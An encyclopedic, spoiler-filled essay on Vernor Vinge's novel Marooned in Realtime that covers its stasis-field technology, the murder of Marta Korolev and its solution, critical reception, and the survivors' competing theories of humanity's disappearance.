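# Marooned in Realtime and the Unexplained Disappearance of Humanity

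## The stasis fields, the survivors and the empty Earth

*Marooned in Realtime* is a 1986 science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American writer who taught at San Diego State University until 2000. The detective story takes place fifty million years from now, when only about three hundred humans are left on Earth. All of them skipped the twenty-third century inside stasis fields, and when they came out, everyone else was gone. The detective solves a murder, but neither he nor Vinge ever explains the disappearance. What follows gives away the whole plot, including the murderer's identity.

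The book is the last of three linked stories. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* gives their publication history. *The Peace War* ran in the magazine *Analog* from May to August 1984, and Bluejay Books published it as a book the same year. The novella "The Ungoverned" appeared in 1985 in the third volume of the anthology *Far Frontiers*. *Marooned in Realtime* ran in *Analog* from May to August 1986, and Bluejay published it as a book that year, on 1 September according to Kirkus Reviews. An omnibus of the two novels, *Across Realtime*, also came out in 1986, and a 1991 edition added the novella. Both novels earned Hugo nominations, according to Jayme Lynn Blaschke, who interviewed Vinge for the magazine *Strange Horizons*.

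The survivors' grudges date from events in the earlier stories. In *The Peace War*, officials at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California use a new invention against the world's armies and governments in 1997. They name themselves the Peace Authority and outlaw technical progress to protect their monopoly, ruling until rebels overthrow them in 2048. In "The Ungoverned", the Republic of New Mexico invades Kansas, which has no government, and the invasion is a fiasco. The hero of that story, a policeman named Wil Brierson, is also the hero of *Marooned in Realtime*.

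Most of the survivors call the disappearance the Extinction, while others call it the Singularity, and each name implies a view of what happened. Vinge uses "technological singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which ordinary humans can no longer understand or predict events. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the online copy of an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected the means to create such an intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterward. One character in the novel thinks the word "Extinction" is absurd and describes the event as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied" (Goodreads, *Marooned in Realtime Quotes*).

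### How a bobble works

A bobble is a sphere in which time has stopped, so nothing inside it changes while it lasts. A machine called a bobbler creates one around a chosen volume of space. The Peace Authority at first mistook bobbles for force fields, and people assumed that anyone inside would suffocate. After about fifty years, the oldest bobbles began to burst, and their occupants came out alive, with no sense that time had passed. By the time of *Marooned in Realtime*, operators set a bobble's duration when they make it.

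Once a bobble exists, no force can affect its contents or shorten its life, not even the heart of a star (Vinge, 1986, *Gestrandet in der Realzeit*, the German edition of the novel, first chapter). Its surface is a perfect mirror that does not scratch or dent, and ash and molten rock do not stick to it. Its edge is perfectly sharp. In the Spanish edition, *Naufragio en el tiempo real* (Vinge, 1986), a bobble closes across the path of a flying robot and cuts it in two. When Wil's house comes out of stasis after a long jump, a clean arc on the ground divides the gray volcanic ash that traveled with the house from the young forest that grew up outside.

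Suppose a traveler sets a bobbler for two hundred years and switches it on. She experiences no time before the bobble bursts, but outside, two centuries pass while the mirrored sphere rests wherever gravity and geology put it. She cannot look out or leave early. When the bobble bursts, she is back in realtime, the characters' word for ordinary time outside a bobble, in which people age and die. She can use the bobbler to travel further forward, but not to go back.

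A mistake in the setting is therefore permanent. In 2048, about a hundred members of the Peace Authority, hiding in a secret base in Cambodia after their defeat, planned a jump of fifty years and got one of fifty million. Their bobble started underground, and over that time the drifting crust carried it some forty kilometers down, to the edge of the magma. The occupants were safe inside but would have died at once when it burst. The novel opens with their rescue. Two other travelers, Yelén and Marta Korolev, set off a long series of hundred-megaton bombs in the rock above, so that the melt rises toward the surface and the bobble floats up with it. The bobble ends up undamaged in a lake of cooling lava, with two thirds of it above the surface.

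The Cambodian bobble will last a few thousand more years, but nobody knows exactly how many. Travelers waiting for an uncertain date use many short bobbles instead of one long one. The Korolevs plan to jump three months at a time, pausing for microseconds after each jump while instruments check whether the Cambodian bobble has burst. Traveling a hundred thousand years this way would take about four hundred thousand pauses, which Yelén estimates the travelers would experience as roughly one second in total.

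The device has many uses besides travel, including defense. Nothing can penetrate a bobble while it lasts, but an enemy can wait outside with weapons ready, or push the bobble into the sun and let it burst there. Vinge explains that advanced travelers counter this with a hierarchy of fighting machines. Machines on short cycles come out of stasis often, check their surroundings and report to machines on longer cycles, with the owner's bobble at the top. A battle can take thousands of years by an outside clock.

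A bobble can be used as a weapon without physically injuring anyone. Wil was closing in on a thief in a seemingly routine case when the thief bobbled him, and he came out a thousand centuries later with his wife and children long gone. Many legal systems of his day treated a forced jump of more than a century as homicide. The usual sentence was to bobble survival equipment and a copy of the trial record beside the victim, then bobble the criminal so that he would emerge slightly later than the victim.

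Nothing in stasis decays, so the survivors also use bobbles to store machinery, documents and sometimes people. The Korolevs rescued two Indian brothers, Rohan and Dilip Dasgupta, and moved them to northern Canada because its ancient rock is a stable place to leave a bobble for a very long time. Spacecraft also use stasis for propulsion. The crew drops a nuclear bomb behind the ship, goes into stasis for a few seconds while the bomb explodes and pushes the ship forward, then comes out and drops another.

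### Missing the twenty-third century

The mystery depends on these rules. Someone in a bobble from 2100 to 2500 has no experience of the year 2250. Nothing she brought along was recording, and the bobble's mirrored surface let in no light. People outside that year could have told her about it, but they disappeared. The only people left are those who happened to be in bobbles, so none of them saw what happened. Walton (2009) gives the same premise in *Murder in deep time*, that everyone vanished except those inside bobbles at the time.

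Hardly any of the survivors entered stasis to escape a catastrophe. Some, like Wil, were kidnapped, and others were fleeing punishment, deserved or not. The Dasguptas hoped to get rich by skipping a couple of centuries while their investments grew. Several of the best-equipped travelers went for adventure. Most first jumps were short, ending between the twenty-fourth and twenty-sixth centuries, when the travelers expected to find a civilization at least as comfortable as the one they had left.

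The survivors came out of stasis to an empty Earth. When the Dasguptas emerged in 2465, many of New Delhi's buildings had collapsed and nobody was there. Those who had brought no supplies, including frivolous travelers and criminals who had fled in a hurry, died quickly or lived a few wretched years. Better-supplied groups, including the New Mexicans, went back into stasis and tried again later in the third millennium, hoping that civilization had revived, but each time they found more forest and less city. Their equipment was wearing out, they had no doctors, and they could not grow enough food. They would have died too without a handful of people who had left near the end of the twenty-second century, with machines that could keep themselves running and collect the other survivors.

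The records were lost sooner than the buildings, because the twenty-third century had kept its knowledge in enormous databases that became unusable within a few decades of the disappearance. Juan Chanson, an archaeologist among the survivors, complains that he has less information about the period than about the Maya. He has spent centuries tracking down and interviewing travelers who saw the Earth in the third millennium, including the Dasguptas. Looters did further damage. Wil's family bobbled presents in 2140 and 2180 to keep him company, but scavenging travelers raided the packages during the first million years.

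### How the survivors can date it

If the last traveler to leave a working civilization left in year L, and the first to find the world empty arrived in year F, the disappearance happened between L and F. Each additional witness either narrows this range or leaves it unchanged. Wil left around 2100 and came out a hundred thousand years later, well after the disappearance, so his account doesn't narrow it.

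The method gives an interval rather than an exact day, however many travelers the survivors question. It also treats the disappearance as a single event. If humanity disappeared gradually, a person who left early in the process might have noticed nothing wrong, and L would mark only a time when the change was still too slight to notice.

The opening chapters give dates on either side of the disappearance. The best-equipped travelers leave late in the twenty-second century, and Marta Korolev speaks of them as people from the 2200s. The Dasguptas' return in 2465 sets the latest possible date, leaving a gap of a little over two and a half centuries. The narrator narrows this to the twenty-third century. Rohan Dasgupta says he and his brother came out about two centuries after the disappearance, which taken literally means the 2260s, though "about" leaves room for decades in either direction.

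Summaries of the book are less reliable than its text on dates and numbers. Kirkus Reviews dates the disappearance only to "the 23rd century". The Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter review (1987) places it in the middle of that century, as Rohan does, but counts five hundred survivors where most sources count three hundred. The blurb of *Gestrandet in der Realzeit* wrongly dates Marta Korolev's killing to roughly the time when humanity vanished, an error that would ruin the plot. She dies fifty million years later, so no evidence from the scene of her death could bear directly on what happened in the twenty-third century.

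### The Earth at fifty million years

At a party early in the novel, a traveler named Don Robinson shows the others a film of the time they have missed. His satellites took a picture of the planet every year, and he plays the pictures first at a million years a minute, then at five million. Ice sheets flicker south and retreat. Australia drifts north into Indonesia and pushes up a mountain range. The soundtrack creaks and crackles, with each second representing thousands of major earthquakes. A string of lakes opens across Southeast Asia, and an inland sea begins to form.

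The survivors' town stands near the equator, in the foothills of those new Indonesian mountains, with the sea to the north. California has broken away along its fault and become an island fifteen hundred kilometers long. The Moon is slightly farther away, too far for a total solar eclipse. The day has grown to a little over twenty-five hours, and Yelén Korolev has decreed that the clock will run for twenty-four hours and then stop until the planet finishes its rotation. Everyone else calls the extra time after midnight the Witching Hour.

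The animals have changed more than the climate. Monkeys with webbed fingers fish along the shore and pick the pockets of anyone who kneels down to them. Spiders live in families and hang colored webs in trees that resemble jacarandas. On the Californian island, a vulture-like bird strikes sparks from stones to set fire to dry brush. Vinge acknowledges others' work on future animals and maps, including Dougal Dixon's *After Man* and the continental projections of Christopher Scotese and Alfred Ziegler, but notes that his Earth differs from theirs.

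The empty Earth is a poor place to investigate where humanity went. Jungle and sea covered the last abandoned cities long ago, so an investigator has to rely mostly on what earlier travelers saw, photographed or carried off.

### The three hundred

Fewer than two hundred people live in the town before the rescue, and the Cambodian bobble holds about a hundred more. Tor Publishing Group's *Marooned in Realtime* also puts the number of living humans at three hundred. The survivors group themselves by when they left. Nearly all are low-techs, who left with roughly the technology of the late twenty-first century. A few high-techs left later, when a private individual could own more than a twentieth-century nation had.

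The gap shows in small things. High-techs wear a headband that connects their thoughts to databases and to autons, robots that act as extra eyes and hands and can defend their owner without orders. During a public quarrel at the rescue, Marta Korolev sits silently with her eyes closed, apparently resting, while steering half a dozen aircraft around the district to clear stragglers from danger. The Korolevs' castle looks like an overgrown temple, and the machinery in its walls monitors everything, so that "no sparrow could fall unremarked," a phrase of Vinge's that Switzer quotes in his review. High-tech medicine holds off old age. Robinson's daughter Tammy has lived ninety years but looks and behaves like a girl of seventeen. Her younger brothers and sisters are the only children in the world, and guests at the party stop talking when it is time to put them to bed.

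The high-techs are not equally equipped either. Monica Raines, an artist who does not want the human race revived, took only what she needed to survive and cannot build automatic factories as the Korolevs can. The others are Juan Chanson, Philippe Genet, Tunç Blumenthal, Jason Mudge, the Robinson family and Della Lu. Each has a past that affects what they think happened in the twenty-third century.

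Two blocs make up most of the low-techs. The larger, which lives in the town, is what remains of the Republic of New Mexico, more than a hundred people under a president, Steve Fraley, who still has generals and a main street of mostly empty offices. The other is the Peace Authority's people, or Peacers, the hundred from Cambodia. Fraley begs the Korolevs to leave the Peacers' bobble in the ground. He blames them for plagues that killed billions early in the twenty-first century, and he believes they were ready in 2048 to kill millions more. Yelén answers that the people in the bobble may include none of the original criminals, and that the colony is too small without them. When the Peacers come out, about five thousand years later, they refuse to live in the town and settle on the opposite shore of the inland sea, nine hundred kilometers away. Both governments have armies that are modern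 by twenty-first-century standards but almost useless against Yelén's machines.

Wil Brierson belongs to neither bloc. The New Mexicans loathe him for his part in their Kansas defeat, and he misses his wife, Virginia, too much to care about anyone's politics. He is also more famous than he deserves. Walton explains that Wil's son grew up to write a series of books with Wil as the detective, so people born after Wil's kidnapping think he was a great investigator. Yelén read about him when she was a child.

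Della Lu was an agent of the Peace Authority in *The Peace War*. Since then she has traveled the galaxy for about nine thousand years of her own life, nearly always alone, and has forgotten how to act human. When Wil first sees her on a beach, she is hairless and almost naked, and her mouth twitches in a way he finds insect-like. He later thinks she may have been trying to remember how to smile. She has the best equipment of anyone and has never taken part in the colony's quarrels.

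Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple from twenty-second-century Hainan, have spent fifty million years of outside time gathering the survivors so that civilization can begin again. In the novel, Marta is closer to the author of the plan than to the assistant Kirkus Reviews calls her. Yelén is an engineer, blunt and by her own account stubborn. Marta, who had managed large projects before they left, was the one who saw that people and technology were heading toward some kind of singularity in the twenty-third century and that travelers would need rescuing afterward. Most of the low-techs resent the couple but like Marta anyway. When someone kills Marta by leaving her behind in realtime, Yelén asks Wil to find the killer and gives him Della Lu as a partner.

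## The murder of Marta Korolev

### How the killing was done

Once the Cambodian bobble was free of the rock, the colonists planned to wait out its last few thousand years in stasis. Before the jump, somebody broke into the Korolevs' computers, which ran the bobblers, and made two changes. The first excluded Marta from the bobbling, so she stayed in realtime while everyone else went into stasis. The second removed the check due three months later. One Goodreads reader remembers the saboteur changing the interval to "never", but the jump lasted about a century, according to Fantasy Book Cafe's review.

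The killing needed both changes. With only the first, the computers would have come out of stasis after three months and found Marta alive. Instead, they stayed in for a century, four hundred times as long. Marta lived for about forty years of it, during which the computers should have checked about 160 times, and died of old age about sixty years before anyone came out. The Publishers Weekly review also gives forty years. A commenter under Jo Walton's *Murder in deep time* remembers eighty, but hardly anyone else does.

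The second change also makes an accident very hard to believe. A fault might leave one person behind, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it also switched off, on the same night, the only safeguard that could have saved her.

Marta could not shorten the wait, because no force can open a bobble early. One of Walton's commenters asks why she didn't spend the decades working out how to drop the murderer's bobble into the nearest ocean. The question is fair, because bobbles can be moved but not broken, and a person who comes out of stasis on the sea floor will drown. Another commenter answers that she didn't know whose bobble to drop, as far as he remembers, and that most of the colony's machines were in stasis or out of her reach.

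### Whether it was murder

Everyone in the novel calls the crime murder, but some readers disagree. Michael S. Schiffer, commenting on Walton's review, thinks it was closer to kidnapping, or to marooning, as in the title. He argues that Marta lived out what people today would consider a more or less reasonable lifespan, and that nobody would call it murder to leave someone on an island for forty years. He still calls the separation "a horrible enough crime itself". In January 2026, a Goodreads reviewer wrote that she wasn't convinced a murder had happened at all. She thought Vinge had his characters insist on it because the facts didn't support it.

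Schiffer's comparison works only if Marta would have died at about that age anyway, and she would not have. With the medicine that keeps Tammy Robinson young, Marta could have expected to live for centuries, barring a fatal injury. The saboteur cut her off from that treatment and made sure that nobody would restore it in time. Someone who locks a diabetic away from insulin has killed her, even if she has plenty to eat and takes weeks to die. Marta took decades to die, but from the same kind of cause. If the saboteur had marooned someone who already had no access to such medicine, Schiffer's argument would be the stronger one.

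The courts of Wil's time were stricter than Schiffer, since many of them counted a long forced jump as homicide even though the victim came out in perfect health. Marta suffered the reverse, because the others traveled forward and she stayed behind. She lost them as completely as Wil lost the people he knew, and unlike him she had no strangers to live among afterward. Wil is investigating a crime similar to the one committed against him, and he also watches for the thief who sent him forward.

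One reader commented on Walton's review that no fictional murder method had ever disturbed him so much, describing it as a sentence of solitary confinement in a survival situation. Fantasy Book Cafe identifies old age as the weapon. The Alexandrian, a review site, calls the crime "a murder completely impossible in the modern world". That is true of the method, which requires one technology that can remove every other human being for a century and another that has made death from old age avoidable.

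### The suspects and the detective

Every suspect was in stasis during the forty years in which Marta was dying, so they all have the same perfect alibi. The usual questions about opportunity therefore don't help Wil. The killer had altered a program beforehand, and Wil has to find out who could have done so.

The Korolevs' defenses were about a hundred years ahead of anything the low-techs knew, so only another high-tech could have broken in, which rules out nearly everyone. Counting the Robinson family as one, there are seven high-techs besides the Korolevs. Wil doesn't rule out Yelén either, because a partner is an obvious suspect in any murder and she knew the computers best.

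Yelén hires Wil because he is the only person left with experience of solving crimes. He also could not have committed the murder. A detective skilled enough to read the Korolevs' computers could have sabotaged them, but Wil lacks that skill, so Yelén can trust him. It also means he can't examine the most important evidence himself. He can question people and read what Marta wrote, but he needs Della Lu to look for traces of the break-in.

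Della is well equipped and neutral, but she is also one of the seven, and Wil cannot tell whether her strangeness is a sign of guilt. He relies on her for the technical side of the case but keeps her on his list of suspects. If she is the murderer, he cannot trust anything she tells him about the computers, and he has no way to check it.

Many people have a reason to want the Korolevs' plan to fail. Raines would be content to see the human race end. The Robinsons want company as they travel on toward the end of the universe. Fraley and the Peacers each want to run the colony themselves. In *Advanced technology, global politics, monopoly power and a struggle for liberty*, Stoddard notes that Vinge also gives the Korolevs' opponents a respectable argument. Nobody elected Yelén and Marta, who hold power because they own the machines. Stoddard credits Vinge with fairness for raising the possibility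 that such a monopoly could turn authoritarian. Because a person could oppose the plan without being a villain, a motive is harder to recognize.

Wil asks each high-tech about Marta and about the disappearance, which they argue about constantly. Their answers show him what each of them is afraid of.

### The diary

Marta's murderer left her alone on the empty Earth, where she lived for forty years and wrote a diary. It records her life from the time when she could still hope for rescue to her old age. Walton calls the diary fascinating and tragic, and says that it is what makes the book so re-readable.

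The diary is also the key to the killer's identity, as Walton notes. Marta had known all the suspects for a long time, and she had decades to think about which of them would do this to her. But she couldn't safely write down a name, because whoever had broken into the Korolevs' computers might well get to the diary before Yelén did and would destroy it if it contained an accusation. A useful clue had to look harmless to the murderer and still mean something to a careful reader on Marta's side. Tropedia's *Across Realtime*, an entry in a fan-written catalog of plot devices, calls the result possibly the "most epic" cryptic final message in the history of detective fiction.

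The diary also matters because the killer has had access to the computers, so any record stored there may be false. Marta's account comes from the one person who was awake. Wil has to interpret it, but he can read it without help from Della or anyone else.

Not everyone finds the solution fair. The Goodreads reviewer who doubted the murder also complained that Wil hardly investigates and works out the answer in the last chapter from almost no clues. The complaint is partly justified. A reader can follow the reasoning that narrows the suspects to the high-techs, but has much less evidence for choosing among them. Marta made her hint obscure enough that the murderer would miss it, and most readers will miss it too. Another Goodreads reader skipped to the last chapter halfway through, meaning to give up on the book afterward, but found so many revelations she couldn't explain that she went back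 and read the rest.

### The attack

Wil forces the issue by making the killer think that he is close to solving the murder. The climax includes the traditional scene in which the detective gathers the suspects to explain the crime. According to Tropedia, the characters discuss this convention while taking part in it.

The break-in went much further than the bobbling program. It gave the killer control of every high-tech's systems except Della's, including the weapons, and the killer turns them all on Della at once rather than wait to be arrested. Yelén had believed she was the strongest person on the planet after Della, but she had been living among machines that would obey the killer.

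Della's machines probably escaped because she had spent most of her life far from Earth, out of the killer's reach. She fights the combined forces of all the others and wins, but the battle destroys much of the colony's equipment and kills about half of the people still alive.

In a single day, the battle reduces the human race from three hundred people to a hundred and fifty. The Korolevs had calculated that the colony would have just enough genetic diversity to survive once the Peacers joined it, which is why they waited so long for the Peacers' bobble to burst. By that calculation, the survivors are too few, and natural births alone will probably not make up the loss.

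### The two culprits

The murderer is Juan Chanson, the archaeologist. Part of his motive is his conviction that aliens destroyed humanity and still threaten those who remain. To someone who believes this, the Korolevs' plan invites a second massacre, because it would bring every living human out of stasis and settle them in one region of one planet for generations. Marta was the plan's chief author, and even resentful low-techs liked her, so her death harmed the plan more than Yelén's would have.

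Chanson's fear that the human race would be exterminated explains his crime but does not excuse it. The outcome is hard to reconcile with his purpose, since he killed about half of the remaining humans.

Kirkus Reviews (1986) mentions that Wil has to deal with two "highly dangerous megalomaniacs". The second is Philippe Genet, whose plan is separate from the murder. The Korolevs had meant to enlarge the population with a bank of zygotes, or fertilized eggs, and the medical equipment to bring them to birth. Genet sabotaged both and kept his own zygote bank and birthing equipment hidden. Once the Korolevs' supply was gone, anyone who wanted the human race to continue would have had to accept his terms.

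This is a much worse form of the danger Stoddard sees in the Korolevs' position. They control the machines everyone depends on, and use them to collect and protect people who mostly dislike the Korolevs. Genet wanted to control whether there would be any more people. He had also made sure that nobody could go elsewhere, while the Korolevs had never stopped the Robinsons or anyone else who preferred to leave.

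Wil also exposes Genet, who has been keeping a hidden bank of zygotes and equipment in order to enslave the other survivors. Through clever maneuvering and a good deal of luck, Wil forces Genet to run for his life and leave the bank behind. The colony gets the zygotes and equipment, which give it a chance of recovering from the battle.

Yelén decides Chanson's punishment herself. The usual sentence in Wil's day was to bobble the criminal so that he came out shortly after his victim, but that would make no sense here because Marta is dead. Yelén instead maroons him alone in realtime, as he marooned Marta, but leaves him the medical care Marta lacked so that old age won't end his solitude.

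### What reviewers made of the mystery

Publishers Weekly called the novel "a bust" as a mystery, mainly because only a few of the central characters are "more than stick figures". Its website dates the review to July 1988, but the review announces a September release of the Bluejay hardcover, which points to 1986. Kirkus Reviews, however, praised a "good old-fashioned murder-mystery" in its issue of 15 August 1986 and called the novel easily Vinge's best work.

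Kirkus admired the book's invention, and the method of the murder is as inventive as anything in it. Publishers Weekly's complaint about the suspects is a serious one for a whodunit, because it is hard to wonder which of seven people did it when each has one fixed idea and not much else. But the solution depends on a fixed idea. Chanson kills because of the belief he has been explaining to everyone from the beginning, and he does not stand out because the other suspects are somewhat flat too.

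Varga (1987), in *Put government in a museum*, calls the detective story "rather well-done" but treats it as only the first of the novel's three levels. She ranks it below the problem of building a free society out of quarrelsome survivors, and well below the question of what happened to everyone else. SF Encyclopedia describes the murder mystery as "narratively arousing" and the background as cold.

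The diary has lasted better than the detective plot. Publishers Weekly had already found it much more intriguing than the mystery. Walton, who reread the book in 2009 to prepare for a panel on the Singularity, wrote that she never tires of the diary. A reader at Worlds Without End ranks it among the highlights. One of Walton's commenters, who had read the serial in high school in his father's copies of *Analog*, still remembered Marta's story but almost nothing about the mystery around it or the people in stasis. His is only one account, but it fits the other reactions. Publishers Weekly's objection to stick-figure characters does not apply to Marta, the one character who writes at length about herself.

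Another commenter defends the mystery form for a reason neither magazine considered. She dislikes Vinge's habit of proving his heroes good by setting them against monstrous villains, usually at the expense of the women in the story. A whodunit has to keep its villain hidden until almost the end, so the rest of the book must succeed on its own merits. She thinks this one does, and that its women are free to do much more than those in his other novels.

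### Two locked rooms

A locked-room mystery is a detective story about a seemingly impossible crime, typically with a body in a room that no one could have entered or left. Marta's death is a version of this in which time, rather than walls, separates the victim from the suspects. She was alone on the planet, and everyone who might have harmed her was sealed up before she began to die. The disappearance of humanity is a similar mystery on a much larger scale, because billions of people vanished and everyone now alive was sealed up when it happened.

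Stoddard distinguishes the "cosmic mystery" of the disappearance from the murder that drives the immediate plot. Wil investigates both, often in the same conversations, but he solves only the murder because he has almost no evidence about the disappearance.

The murder case had a witness outside the bobbles, who left a diary. The people outside the bobbles in the twenty-third century left nothing comparable. Their databases decayed within decades, and no traveler has found an account by anyone who was there at the end. Wil also knows roughly what happened to Marta before he starts. She grew old and died because somebody changed a program, and he only has to find out who. He doesn't know whether anyone died when humanity disappeared, so he can't be sure there was a crime, let alone a culprit with a motive.

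Wil catches the murderer, Chanson, by bluffing. Chanson is alive, within earshot and afraid of exposure, and he gives himself away by attacking. A bluff would not work on the larger puzzle of humanity's disappearance, because whatever emptied the Earth, if it was an agent at all, has shown no sign of listening for fifty million years. Wil can only keep examining traces that were poor to begin with.

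Solving the murder does not settle anything about the disappearance either. Chanson's exposure as the murderer does not discredit his theory of an alien attack, because his guilt shows only what the belief led him to do.

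## The view that humanity was destroyed

Chanson tells anyone who will listen that aliens killed the human race. He makes the case at the Robinsons' party, on the night of the jump that strands Marta. A crowd gathers around him, and Rohan Dasgupta argues back. Wil has heard the argument before and walks off toward the dance floor. He thinks bringing up the Extinction in small talk is like discussing theology, and depressing as well.

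### An attack from outside

Chanson starts with damage that neglect could not have caused. His pictures show Los Angeles as a crater fifty kilometers across and Beijing as a large lake. He adds that someone with the right equipment can still find proof of nuclear explosions. That is physically reasonable even after fifty million years, because nuclear explosions produce uranium-236. Its half-life is about 23 million years, so more than a fifth of it would remain.

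Chanson also has two messages that he calls the death cries of the human race. The first is the Norcross graffiti, which he has reconstructed and which is about an invasion. The second is a perforated vanadium tape that a traveler named Sánchez found on Charon, Pluto's largest moon. Chanson doesn't quote either message at the party. If he is reading them correctly, they are the closest thing to testimony from the people who vanished.

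He concludes from all this that someone launched a massive attack on a population that was somehow helpless. He says that anyone who studies the evidence properly will also find signs of outside influence, and that the attackers therefore weren't human.

Rohan objects that he and his brother saw no trace of nuclear or laser weapons in the ruins of New Delhi. For him, only weeks have passed since he left those ruins, so his memory is fresh. Chanson agrees about Delhi but replies that Rohan saw a very small part of the picture, because most early returners had no equipment for studying what they found. This is a fair answer, since attackers may not have treated every city alike. But Chanson doesn't explain how they emptied Delhi without bombs.

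The hardest part of Chanson's case to explain is why humanity would have been "somehow helpless." People as well armed as the high-techs should have put up a fight that scarred the whole planet. Chanson's own crime suggests how this could have been prevented. He took over the other high-techs' weapons, and attackers who did the same to an entire civilization would have faced billions of people with no working defenses.

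A woman standing beside Rohan asks what became of the aliens and worries that they might come back. Chanson is delighted, because this is why he wants the survivors to keep watch at the edge of the solar system. Her question also raises a good objection to his theory. The attackers, if there were any, killed billions of people but neither settled the planet nor stayed to kill the survivors. They could have dropped the bobbles into the sun or waited for them to burst, but nobody did that to the Dasguptas, and the Korolevs went on gathering survivors for fifty million years. Chanson can answer that the aliens overlooked the bobbles or lost interest. Either is possible, but he would be guessing at their motives, since he knows of them only through their supposed victims.

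### War and engineered disease

Chanson also describes the main rival theory, that the war people had feared in the twentieth century finally came and destroyed the world. He looks at Monica Raines as he says it, and she smiles sourly but doesn't let him provoke her. The narrator says she belongs to the school that thinks people are no good, and that the Extinction is no mystery to her.

The novel's backstory supports her view better than her own arguments at the party do. If Fraley is right, the Peace Authority's war and plagues had already brought the human race close to extinction. Yelén dismisses the bombs of that era as popguns, and by 2200 private citizens had far more destructive power than the governments of 1997.

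Raines's argument doesn't require most people to be bad. As such power spreads, the danger depends less on the average owner than on the worst one. Suppose a hundred million people owned the means to wipe out everyone else, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using them in any given year. On average, somebody would try every ten years, and the chance of getting through a century without an attempt would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. These numbers are only an illustration, and an attempt could fail, because defenses improve too.

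Two critics think Vinge rejects this explanation because humans are too tough for it. Joshua Raulerson's *Introduction* (2013) to his book *Singularities* attributes to Vinge the belief that people are far too resourceful to be wiped out by a nuclear exchange. Stephens (2015), in the master's thesis *The Technological Singularity*, likewise writes that humans in the novel are too resilient for "such petty catastrophes". Whether they are right depends on the weapons of the period and on the people who lived off Earth or had bobblers.

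The weapons were powerful enough to devastate the Earth. Yelén tells her audience that the bombs used to free the Peacers' bobble released more energy in a few seconds than all of humanity's wars. The narrator puts the total at about a hundred times the nineteenth-century eruption of Krakatoa. Korolev, the survivors' town, is fifteen hundred kilometers from the site and close to the equator, yet thick ice covers the ground there every morning, the sun rarely shows through the dust, and the jacaranda-like trees die. Two private citizens caused this damage during a rescue, using clean bombs and taking every precaution, whereas their descendants' enemies would have taken none. However, everyone in the town survives, as do some of the fishing monkeys on the beach.

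People off Earth are a greater difficulty for the theory. If human beings left the tape on Charon, they had traveled as far as Pluto. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) recounts that in the early twenty-third century, a group at the other end of the solar system was learning to distill antimatter from the sun. A war confined to Earth would not have killed these people, and any settlement that could feed itself and repair its machines would have survived. The theory therefore works only if the war reached every settlement, or if the settlements depended on Earth and slowly died out without it.

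The people in bobbles did not die, so the war must have killed only those in realtime. But anyone who owned a bobbler and had a few seconds' warning could have escaped into the future. A war should therefore have produced many refugees who left in the last days and could describe missile attacks, yet hardly any of the survivors entered stasis to escape a catastrophe. Some refugees may have left without supplies and starved when they emerged, as other unprepared travelers did. It is harder to believe that none of the well-equipped ones survived to tell Chanson about the war. A surprise attack would explain their absence. So would a war fought largely with bobblers, since the winner could have bobbled the losers and dropped them into the sun, but neither explanation accounts for what happened to the winner.

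Raulerson and Stephens are right about the kind of war people feared in the twentieth century. Their argument is weaker if they mean any war at all, because attackers had access to the same technology that made people hard to kill.

Engineered disease fits Rohan's account of Delhi better than bombs do, because it would empty a city and leave the buildings to fall down by themselves. It needs no army, and it could explain Chanson's helpless population. The earlier plagues are an imperfect precedent, because they left enough people to rebuild even though, as Yelén points out, there was no decent medical care. A disease that killed everyone two centuries later would have had to overcome far better medicine and spread without symptoms at first, so that ships' crews and distant settlements caught it before anyone on Earth fell ill.

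A plague should have left billions of bodies, many in rooms where bones could last for centuries. At the party, Rohan mentions the collapsed buildings and the absence of weapon marks but says nothing about bones. The brothers' survival is weak evidence against a plague, because a germ that lived only in people would have died out with its last host.

### Ecological collapse

Raulerson and Stephens also list ecological collapse among the theories that characters put forward. This theory would suit Raines, who would like the Earth to stay as it is, without people. Her low opinion of humanity fits ecological collapse as well as it fits a war in which humanity destroyed itself.

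The theory has an advantage over war as an explanation because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The Korolevs meant only to save a hundred people, yet they buried a coastline in ash and flattened its forest with a tidal wave. If millions of people had as much power as the Korolevs, and each had a good reason for some huge project, the side effects could add up to a collapse. It might take decades, and it would leave Delhi much as Rohan found it.

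Damage bad enough to kill every human being would also have harmed other species, so early travelers should have found dead forests and barren soil. Instead, they found forest spreading over the cities. But the Dasguptas arrived about two centuries after the disappearance. Vinge's narrator expects nature to recover from the rescue in a century or two, so it could also have recovered from a disaster of the same kind before they arrived.

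It is much harder to see why ecological collapse would have killed the rich. High-techs could have waited out a bad century in stasis or moved off the planet. Hunger would have killed the poor first and might never have reached the Korolevs' neighbors. The collapse could have weakened a civilization that something else destroyed, but it is the least likely of these theories to have emptied the solar system by itself.

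### An act of God

Jason Mudge, the religious believer among the high-techs, thinks the disappearance was an act of God. An omnipotent being could take people from Charon as easily as from Delhi, whatever weapons they had, and could choose whether to leave bones behind. Mudge can therefore account for how complete the disappearance was, which is the hardest thing for the war and ecological theories to explain.

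For the same reason, Mudge's theory predicts no particular trace. A crater at Los Angeles and an undamaged Delhi are both consistent with divine judgment. Chanson's theory would be seriously weakened if his nuclear residues turned out to be natural, but no discovery could weaken Mudge's in that way.

Mudge's view fits poorly with who was left behind. If God had separated the saved from the damned, the two groups would be expected to differ morally, but the survivors are a mixture of criminals, victims and fortune-seekers who share only the fact that they were in bobbles at the time. A natural event would have spared exactly these people because it could not reach inside a bobble, a limit that need not have applied to God. Mudge can reply that God's reasons are hidden, and no one in the novel can prove him wrong.

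### Whether Vinge rules the theories out

According to Raulerson, Vinge considers and dismisses the alien, ecological and nuclear theories one by one until "only one possible explanation remains": that humanity rose to a higher form of existence. Stephens agrees that Vinge disregards all the others. Other critics treat the question as settled. *Murder in deep time* says that everyone outside the bobbles disappeared "in a Singularity", and SF Encyclopedia says that an evolving humanity left the Earth behind. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* is more careful, noting that Vinge seems to favor this explanation but never says so outright.

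The reasons Raulerson gives for the dismissals are mostly about taste: alien invasion is paranoid and too pessimistic for Vinge, ecological crisis is "tree-hugging nonsense", and nuclear war is "so twentieth century". These reasons aren't evidence about what happened in the twenty-third century, since an old-fashioned theory can still be true.

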